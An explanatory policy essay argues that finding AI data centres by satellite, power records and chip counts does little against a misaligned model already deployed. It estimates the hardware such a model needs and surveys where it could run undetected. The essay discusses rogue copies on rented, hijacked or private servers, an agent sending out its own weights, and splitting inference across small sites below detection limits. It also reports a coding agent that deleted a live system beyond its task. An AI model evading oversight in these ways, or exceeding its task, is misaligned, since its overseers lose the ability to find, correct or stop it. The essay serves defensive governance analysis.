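# Why finding AI data centres does little against a misaligned model already in use

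## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy hold that governments can restrain dangerous AI much as they have restrained nuclear weapons, by watching a few large sites and a scarce supply of materials and leaving everyone else alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how, under the nuclear treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check those declarations on site. In the AI version, governments would watch specialised computer chips instead of uranium, and data centres instead of enrichment plants.

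Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. On the book's companion site, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they write that limits on AI research need be no more invasive to the average person's life than controls on the spread of nuclear weapons technology. They reason that creating a cutting-edge AI takes a great deal of electricity and an extraordinary number of specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers make. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, they explain that a ban would mean closing some enormous data centres and stopping production of the most advanced AI chips, and that most people would not notice the difference. They say this depends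 on the world acting soon, because better chips and methods may one day bring serious AI development within reach of a laptop.

All of that concerns the creation of an AI. Suppose instead that an AI already exists, that its aims differ from those its developers intended, and that it is running on ordinary commercial computers. Nobody has to build anything new for that to happen. The nuclear approach might miss this case because of how developers make a model and what they have when they finish.

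### What training leaves behind

The AI models at issue are large neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units. A model's *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units, and the model's abilities depend on them. *Training* is the long computation that sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, which takes moderate computing and a lot of human labour.

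*Inference* means running the finished model to get outputs. It happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question, and at each step taken by an AI agent (a model with tools such as a web browser, which pursues a task with little supervision). A single query needs far less computing than training did, but *AI Governance Day*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), calls the total "still very large", since the big companies answer millions of queries a day. A firm with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs huge data centres just to serve them, but running one copy of the model for one job does not require a huge data centre.

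When training ends, the developer has a file containing the model's weights. Copying this file costs almost nothing compared with producing it. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so copies from one training run can operate at the same time in the developer's own buildings, in rented data centres on two continents and on a university's machines. Copies held elsewhere would keep working even if the training site were demolished.

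This difference between chips and files is an old theme in the field. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives it as a reason to regulate hardware: chips are physical goods that a government can hand out or withhold, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or models is much harder. That is a good reason to start with hardware if the aim is to decide who can make a powerful model. But once the model exists and is itself the danger, the difficulty of restricting access to it becomes a problem.

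*Deployment* is putting a model to use. Bengio and colleagues include both a developer's use of its own model inside the company and service to customers. Customers usually reach a model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines owned by the developer or by a *compute provider*, a company that rents out computing capacity or access to running models. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer of such an *open-weight model* no longer controls where it runs. A deployed model may therefore be running inside its developer, serving customers, or running elsewhere as a copy that a person downloaded or stole, or that the model itself sent out.

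A *misaligned model* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It may do so for a long time without visibly misbehaving, while answering customers from a licensed data centre. A *rogue AI* is a misaligned model that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. The difference matters for detection because a misaligned model in its developer's own data centre is running at a site that is already known.

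The line between making a model and using one is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Someone who has a model's weights can keep training it on a small scale. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They add that distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing models, since it needs a teacher, though it can spread their abilities faster. Here "training" means the long computation that produces a model or changes it substantially, and light adjustment of an existing model counts as closer to use.

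### The argument in steps

*Facility detection* means finding and identifying sites that house many AI chips, by satellite or aerial imagery, power use, business records or chip counts. A large site needs transmission lines and gives off a great deal of waste heat, and Scher and colleagues (2025) rely on both signs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Researchers often state the size of a site in *H100-equivalents*, one of which is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about a kilowatt with its share of the server's power, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. Detection becomes much harder below roughly that size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*.

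The objection to relying on facility detection runs as follows.

1. Facility detection finds sites. It can establish that a building holds many AI chips and, with luck, who owns them.
2. The people who need new large sites are mainly those who build new models.
3. A model that already exists can run on sites that are already there, among them commercial data centres that nobody has tried to hide.
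4. Facility detection therefore reveals little about such a model. No new building goes up, and even a complete list of the world's data centres would leave open which of them is running it.
5. Anyone who claims that defence against rogue AI needs no *mass surveillance* (routine monitoring of a population's activity or communications without suspicion of any individual) must therefore rest the claim on something other than facility detection, or narrow it to the building of new models.

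The general point already appears in AISafety.info's short explainer *What are the limitations of compute governance?*, which lists as one limitation that people can run existing models with much less computing power than it took to train them. The numbered version adds a consequence for the argument about surveillance.

Step 2 includes the word "mainly" because companies also build large data centres for inference. A new data centre is therefore weak evidence of a new model, whether or not an existing model needs a new site.

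Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that they write about stopping research on the way to smarter-than-human AI, and do not promise that satellites will find a rogue model. The narrowing in step 5 may therefore not weaken their case, provided that no sufficiently dangerous model exists when the ban begins. They also want to close large data centres, not only find them, and closure would remove some of the machines on which an existing model could run.

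Other proposals leave those machines on. In Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China jointly regulate AI chips. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, by Buteau, summarises the regime as constraining dangerous new training runs while letting existing systems continue inference and commercial work. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 without "any attempt to hunt down existing open-weight models". He offers this as proof of the plan's restraint, but for step 3 it also means that models already in circulation stay there.

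### A site and its workload

Someone can locate a data centre without knowing anything about what its chips are doing, but discussions of AI verification often don't separate the two. The computation a set of chips is running is its *workload*. *Workload verification* means checking that computation, for example whether it is training or inference, and with which model.

The specialist literature treats finding data centres and checking what they do as separate problems. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish detecting hidden capacity from preventing violations at known, monitored facilities. For hidden sites they list tools such as satellites, electricity records and informants. For known sites they list inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on or beside the chips, and re-running a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. Baker and colleagues (2025),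 in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise list imagery and inspections for undeclared clusters separately from "workload classification". The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location of computing resources and their allocation to training or inference as separate things one could verify.

The confusion may arise partly because the same signal can serve both purposes. A utility's records of a building's total electricity use may help to locate it, and Baker and colleagues suggest that measurements of power draw may also help to distinguish AI development from deployment. The term *chip tracking* can also mislead, because it sounds like oversight of AI but means only recording where AI chips are and who owns them, from factory to data centre.

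Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find out where the existing ones are. They then move the chips to data centres that each side may audit. Neither government learns what the other's chips are computing until this second stage.

Data centre operators can easily learn some things about the workloads they run. Heim and colleagues note that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, whereas chips used for training typically read data stored on site, and that operators can see the traffic without seeing its content. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that compute providers can work out the type and amount of a workload from non-confidential information, most of which they already hold.

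Knowing the type of a workload still doesn't identify the model running it. Nearly everything customers do with AI counts as inference. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends a chip registry and a retrofit that would restrict data centres to inference. These measures make sense as a barrier to secret training, but they wouldn't stop a misaligned model already in use, because its chips would be registered and its workload would be inference.

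Suppose a misaligned model is running on a hundred rented chips in a large commercial data centre. Satellite images show a data centre that has been known for years. The chip registry lists the hundred chips at the correct address, held by a known compute provider. A check on the type of workload correctly identifies it as inference. None of this accurate information reveals the model's aims. To notice the problem, someone would have to know which model is running and probably what it is doing, and that information is much closer to the private business of whoever is paying for the chips.

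Different evidence bears on each step of the argument. Step 1, that facility detection finds sites, depends on how small a site can be found using imagery, power records and chip counts, and on how hard its owner works to hide it. Step 3, that an existing model can run on existing sites, is largely arithmetic about how many chips a copy needs and how much capacity is available to rent or steal. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond the limits their operators had set, test step 4, because in each case somebody noticed, and it matters who noticed and how. Step 2, the link between new sites and new models, raises the possibility that control over training and chips could reduce the problem in advance by limiting which models get built and who can run them.

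Step 5 leaves the most questions open. It depends on whether anything other than facility detection could reveal a misaligned model on ordinary servers, and whether using that method would amount to mass surveillance. Alexander answers that concern about chip rules by comparing them to the rules for factories and pharmacies that handle controlled medicines, but monitoring what models do while people use them differs from inspecting a chip factory. The nuclear comparison also needs examining. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker presenting a treaty proposal asks the audience to take the nuclear, biological and chemical precedents as evidence only that governments have done such things "to some extent".

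## What can satellites, power records and chip counts find?

Step 1 of the argument is that facility detection finds sites, and public evidence supports this for large sites. Researchers have used commercial satellite photographs and local paperwork to locate dozens of the world's biggest AI data centres, and they think most of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The same methods work much less well for small sites and reveal very little about what happens inside a site of any size.

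### Heat, paperwork and electricity

Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat from the building is usually the best clue in a picture taken from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the non-profit research institute compiles its public database of large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls; a row of backup generators, usually diesel; and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

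The analysts usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, then use satellite images to locate the site. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's in New Albany, Ohio.

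Once analysts have located a site, they estimate its size from its cooling equipment. They enter the number of fans, the fans' diameter and the floor space of each cooling unit into a statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat the site can shed. They divide that figure by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the *IT power*, the electricity available to the computing equipment. They then work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and convert IT power into a number of chips and then into H100-equivalents.

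At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, and a permit document listed a water flow that implies almost the same figure. But for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the same method first gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken a different kind of cooler for cooling towers.

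Air quality permits provide a separate check. A data centre normally needs one because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application usually gives the number and capacity of the generators. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site, so these figures roughly indicate how much power it will draw, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Companies, grid operators and tax offices also publish useful details. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's six estimates of the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. All this depends on local governments putting their files online, which many do in the United States but far fewer may do elsewhere.

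Repeated photographs are especially useful for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares what companies announced with what pictures showed. In April 2025 the developer Khazna said the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. In Memphis, Tennessee, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

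Despite these successes, the same study concludes that satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or to following what they do after construction, when the only visible activity may be cars in the car park. The study mostly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities.

Utility power records can help identify a data centre because it draws a high, steady load around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, smelters and paper mills also draw steady loads, so this pattern suggests a data centre without proving it. The utility also has to cooperate, and its records won't include a site that generates all its own electricity off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records as a complement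 to imagery, since a building that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other.

### How small a site can they find?

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper asks how these clues fade as a site shrinks, and compares sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents.

A site with 10,000 chips has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, using tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Yet the building can be only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A small building with an array of big towers is therefore unusual, and analysts can look for it.

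A site with 1,000 chips, drawing about 1 MW, can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same ordinary exterior, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

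Electricity records stop being useful over the same range. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and warned that this was probably an undercount. Even with cryptocurrency mines (137 in the United States alone), smelters and chemical plants added, an inspector could plausibly check the whole list against satellite images. Above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and a steady load of that size also resembles that of ordinary businesses, which number in the millions in the United States.

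The paper's evidence that satellites work at 10 MW comes largely from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite imagery. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. These results fit the account of cooling towers, but they are weak evidence for the smallest size the classifier can detect. The sample evidently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The results also don't show how many laundries and factories the classifier would mistake for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

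Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single piece of open research. They say it is enough to show that detection is possible at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 10,000 level as "mostly detectable" and recommend satellites as a first filter, with other methods to confirm.

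Satellite images reveal data centres by their cooling equipment, so the smallest site they can detect depends on its power use. As chips improve, the same cooling supports more computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that Google's site there holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 in 2028. If the projection is right, a site just small enough to escape notice could by then do nearly three times as much computing as it could today.

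Some proposals need to find far smaller clusters than any of these. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, and 16 H100s draw roughly as much power as a few electric ovens. Nobody proposes to find clusters that small by satellite, so the treaty would have to rely on declarations and chip tracking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several data centres, each with 5,000 chips for example, may increasingly be able to train one model together. That is about half the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. This possibility is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

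### Counting chips by owner

A chip count starts from sales. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter and has said several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates shows how the institute divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using financial analysts' estimates, and then checks the shares against each company's capital spending. The institute assigns Google's own chips to Google and Amazon's to Amazon. The method involves no data-centre inspections, and its results come with error bars.

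Epoch's data on AI chips covers most of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million chips, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It assigned about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mixed group of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, and they estimate that about a million would be left with no known owner. They use that number as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. The ceiling is very high, since a million chips in one place would rank with the largest AI sites in existence, but photographs could not provide such a limit.

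Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies named above held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An inspector could trace the ownership of most of it from those five companies' books.

Knowing the owner doesn't reveal the location, though. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located sites holding only 15% of the total. They describe this as a share of chips, but Epoch measures it as a share of computing capacity. The figure was already old when they used it, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates it to November 2025, when Epoch launched the database. Epoch's more recent estimate, as of 6 November 2026, is 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

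A threefold rise in a year suggests that the 15% reflected how much a small team had searched more than what the method can achieve. The remaining 55% is not a measure of hidden capacity, because Epoch mostly covers the United States, leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and puts the largest first. The 96 sites in its database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 157 MW each, which is more than fifteen times the 10 MW at which Clymer's classifier did well. Epoch says that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the total. It also has trouble with some large ones, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects that design to become less workable as chips draw more power.

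The ownership data also has gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes chips smuggled past export controls from its figures for China, and presumably counts them under other owners. It also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud provider, not the company using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent AI developers, own very few of the chips they use, so even a perfect ownership register would list few chips under their names.

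### Sites that someone wants to hide

Everything so far assumes that owners aren't trying to hide their data centres. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider hiding 100,000 difficult. They admit that nobody has studied concealment much.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a leading model on the seabed. Microsoft ran an 864-server capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of its servers failed. A Chinese company, Highlander, operates underwater data centres commercially. The largest underwater data centres are tiny by AI standards. The paper considers a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW and might need 75 to 100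 separate capsules.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a data centre in a sealed capsule on the seabed, while power and cooling are manageable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many faults in such clusters need a technician to unplug, clean or replace a part, which nobody can do inside the capsule. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays, but it would do so only if secrecy mattered more to it than cost or speed.

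The paper argues that a cluster on the seabed would be hard to find once it was running. Its heat would rarely show at the surface, and underwater microphones would have to be fairly close and might not distinguish it from other electrical installations at sea. Building it would be much more conspicuous. It would need pressure vessels from a limited number of shipyards, and cables laid by a world fleet of about 60 ships, only some of which can lay power cable. Observers can watch the shipyards and ships by satellite, and can also track the ships by their transponders. The paper concludes that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a building that passes for ordinary industry.

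The Ajman pictures and the seabed study both indicate that a site is easiest to detect during construction. A site finished before monitoring began may leave little to find. That makes a treaty about new models harder to enforce, but its inspectors could still ask for declarations and search for anything missing from them. A misaligned model running on existing servers, as in step 3, involves no construction to detect.

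### Why a picture can't show what the chips are doing

A successful search can give an analyst a sharp image of a large data centre, its permits, its power draw and its owner's name. Epoch AI notes that the sites in its database may be used to experiment on models, train them or deploy them. Cooling towers look the same in all three cases, because chips give off heat whatever they are computing.

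Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity about equally between research and development and inference in 2025, whereas research and development took the larger share in 2024. Epoch learned of this large change from reported figures about the company, and could not have learned of it from satellite images. Even the reported split is coarse, because "research and development" combines many experiments with the final training runs. Epoch's earlier work suggests that the experiments used more of OpenAI's computing than the final training runs did in 2024.

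Undeclared training inside a known site would be just as hard to photograph. Epoch estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Colossus 2, xAI's larger site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million, so one such run would occupy perhaps 4% of it at most. Its electricity use would also be hard to pick out, because data centres typically average only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, owing to idle time and maintenance. A run at the 2026 frontier would take up far more of the site, but it would still use chips that were already there, so the roof would look the same before and after it started.

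Network traffic helps an operator tell training from inference, but it is much less useful to an observer outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips training a model together exchange data over the site's internal network, while the traffic going in and out is modest and intermittent. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a workload from its power use would probably be difficult if a capable state were trying to disguise it, and more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Inspectors with that access would be doing workload verification, which needs the operator's consent or a legal power to enter.

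Facility detection can find places where somebody could train a large model, and it works best while they are under construction. This helps a government that wants to stop anyone from secretly building a rival to the biggest known sites. But a company or state that already has a large declared site could break a ban on training there without changing anything a satellite can photograph, so the common claim that satellites can "detect training" is too strong.

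It is often unclear even who uses a data centre. Epoch has measured Google's Omaha site in detail, down to the fans, but lists its user, Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, as "speculative". At other sites, a cloud company owns the chips and rents them to an AI developer under terms that Epoch says are often secret.

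## Where would a misaligned model that is already deployed run?

Facility detection works fairly well down to sites of about 10 MW. Whether it could reveal a finished model depends on how much hardware the model needs to run, which is roughly ten thousand times less than a large training run uses. The figures below are calculated from round assumptions, not measured at a real site, and several could be off by a factor of two without changing the conclusion.

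### Training a model and running one

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on pairs of numbers. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is fifty times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify potentially dangerous models (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*).

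To finish in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), the chips must together perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵, but chips that train a model together are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for one another. If each reaches 40% of its peak, the developer needs about 145,000 chips, which draw 145 MW at a kilowatt each. Scher and Thiergart's higher figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s would bring the total to nearly 190 MW. A developer who used 10,000 chips to try to stay near the detection limit would need almost four years to finish the same run.

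Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example of the hardware needed to run a model, because its size is public. The French company Mistral published its weights on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can hold the model, and they draw about 14 kW.

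Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text. This reduces the computation it needs but not the memory, so a few chips wouldn't be enough to run it. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, explains in a guide to Mistral's earlier models that one part of the model selects which groups of parameters to use, and can select only from groups that are already loaded.

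| Workload | H100s needed | Power at 1 kW each | Copies that fit within 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 145,000 | 145 MW | none |
| One copy of a model the size of Large 4 | 14 | 14 kW | about 710 |
| One copy of a model ten times larger | 132 | 132 kW | about 75 |

At Scher and Thiergart's higher power figure, about 550 copies of the smaller model would fit within 10 MW. The table includes a larger model because the leading closed developers mostly keep their models' sizes secret. Even a model ten times the size of Large 4 would need only a little over 1% of the power at which satellites start to work well for finding data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 12-metre container that has room for 100 H100s and nothing distinctive on the outside. It could hold seven copies of Large 4.

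The minimum of 14 H100s leaves only about 70 gigabytes for the model's conversations, and H100s usually come eight to a server, so an operator would probably use at least 16. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at that size. But it counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure computing speed, and the limit on running a model is mostly memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Thunder Compute, and is about as fast as the H100. Eight H200s could therefore hold Large 4 while counting as only about eight H100-equivalents, half the treaty's threshold.

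Training can also be harder to detect than the comparison suggests. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. A rack of 72 such chips draws roughly 120 kW, so 4,000 chips draw about 7 MW. In a building by themselves, they would fall below the 10 MW level too. Step 2 of the argument, that mainly the builders of new models need large new sites, is therefore strongest for the most expensive training runs and weaker for those of somewhat less advanced models.

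### On the developer's own machines

A misaligned model that its developer runs for customers or staff uses the developer's existing hardware, which for a popular model means many thousands of chips in known data centres. The developer may well build new sites as demand grows, but it would do the same for a well-behaved model.

The developer sees the most because it controls the weights and can record the model's inputs and outputs. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company sees the power use and network traffic. Customers see their own conversations, and outsiders see only the data centre building, which they already knew about.

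In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI about how outsiders might detect AI systems that are no longer under human control. They distinguish an agent that breaks out and gathers resources for itself from one that an organisation has legitimately installed but that goes beyond what its operators intended. They worry about the installed agent in the nearer term because current systems already have the abilities it needs. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They also found that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so the insiders who can see the most may gradually stop checking.

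Fewer people can observe a model used inside its developer than one offered to the public. Ord points out that a company could devote a lot of computing power to using its best model to help train the next one, and that the AI Act's threshold, as he reads it, requires oversight only once a model is deployed in the EU. Outsiders might then not know how capable the leading models were. An internal agent may also have more opportunity to do harm. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud infrastructure could create new computing resources or send out model weights, which a customer-service chatbot could not. Copies running elsewhere could come from such an agent.

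### Through a commercial provider

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that stores notes, passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The program can run on a laptop or a small rented server with no AI chips. At each step, it sends text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and sends back the reply, so the weights never leave the provider.

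An agent like this costs little to run. Mistral charges $2.10 per million *tokens* (words or parts of words) that Large 4 writes. An agent writing 20 tokens a second would produce about 1.7 million tokens a day, which would cost about $3.60, plus a charge for the text it reads. The provider doesn't need to build a new site or install extra chips to run it.

The provider knows the account, payment method and amount of use, and may also hold the text, depending on what it has promised its customers. The owner of the machine running the program could find the program there. Bollinger and colleagues think capable agents can be detected most reliably in the traffic to these providers, because only a few cloud companies run the strongest models. They add that the companies that could see this traffic are not the ones now watching for AI safety risks.

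The provider can also stop the agent by closing its account, if it knows which account to close. The program might then switch to another company's model. Unintended aims that came from the agent's instructions and notes would move with the program, but those that training had put into the original model would stay with the provider.

### As a copy on rented or hijacked machines

Many data centres rent out suitable groups of chips by the hour, so a copy of the weights that has left its developer does not need its own data centre. It might run on chips that somebody pays for, or on chips whose owner doesn't know about it.

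Either way, the data centre is already known, and the extra load is trivial. Fourteen chips are about a ten-thousandth of a site the size of the training cluster above, much less than the normal variation in a data centre's power use.

The developer might notice a terabyte file leaving its systems, but once the copy is running elsewhere, the developer can't read its outputs or switch it off. The compute provider is then in the best position to notice the copy. The provider knows who is paying and which machines they use, though it normally has no reason to read their data. If the machines are hijacked, their owner might notice an unexpected bill or slower work. Closing one customer's account also doesn't stop a copy running at another company.

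### On private hardware

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model to run it. Mistral advertises that customers can run Large 4 on their own machines, which is a real benefit for a hospital or government department that handles private data. Large 4 is only an example of size here, and there is no evidence that it is misaligned.

A misaligned model that is already deployed could run on one or two servers in an office or a university. The servers' owner can see everything the model does, but possibly nobody else can see any of it, since there is no provider or customer account. The servers draw about a seventh of 100 kW, a load that is already low enough to blend in with ordinary businesses. Smaller open-weight models can run on consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

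Bollinger and colleagues compare agents that run in a cloud service, partly on the user's own machine, or entirely on it, and find that outsiders can see less at each stage. This limits their claim that every reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent must pass through a few cloud companies, because a model with a trillion parameters can now do all its reasoning in one room. The claim holds for closed models whose weights stay with the developer, but for open models only as long as they remain far behind closed ones.

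Open models are not very far behind closed ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, puts the gap at four to eight months, depending on the test. It also says that users can quickly and cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. Someone who does this to commit a crime is misusing the model, which may be doing just what that person asked. If the model itself is misaligned, the owner of the private server it runs on may be the only person able to notice.

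### Would a large rogue operation give itself away?

Seven hundred is the number of loaded copies of the weights, and each can work on many tasks at once. It therefore can't be compared directly with the "millions", quoted by Ord, that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a developer to be able to run on the chips that trained its model.

As a rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per active parameter to write one token, or about 10¹¹ operations for Large 4. Assuming 14 H100s reach a tenth of their peak speed, they can write about 13,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 670 agents writing 20 tokens a second each. The 145,000 chips from the training run could then support about seven million agents, which agrees with Amodei's "millions", and a 10 MW site could support nearly half a million. In practice an operator would load fewer copies and spread each over more chips, since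 14 chips don't have enough spare memory for hundreds of long conversations.

These numbers favour a hidden operator, but they are based on the assumption that each agent does only a modest amount of thinking per task. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from *inference scaling*, letting a model do far more computing on a question before it answers. In a 2025 essay, Ord works out how this affects the number of copies that can run. If each task takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks a day. Ord concludes that stolen weights would be worth less and open-weight models would be less dangerous, because whoever ran them would have to pay for the extra inference.

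The arithmetic supports him on large operations. A million agents of the modest kind would need about 21 MW. If they did a hundred times as much computing in the same time, they would need about 2 GW, roughly a seventh of the IT power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. That much hardware wouldn't fit in a container, and nobody could take it from a cloud company without customers noticing that their machines were gone. This limits how much a rogue AI could do with copied weights, and it's the best reason to think that hardware would eventually reveal such an operation.

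But a site that large would still look like an ordinary commercial one. Ord gives a simple formula for all the computing that a model uses over its life:

C ≈ N × D + P + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, P the computing used for post-training, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4, Ord uses N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 1,000. Pre-training then takes about 10²⁵ operations, and inference, the computing used to answer questions, exceeds that after ten billion answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that point in ten days. Ord reports that inference does usually exceed training for commercial frontier models. Companies therefore have an ordinary reason to build gigawatts of capacity for inference, and a stronger one when their models reason at length.

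Inference is also easier than training to divide among sites, because chips answering separate questions hardly need to communicate, while chips training one model benefit greatly from being in one place. The 21 MW for a million modest agents could be split across three 7 MW sites, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. Ord concludes that governments will find it harder to keep track of frontier models by following the largest data centres.

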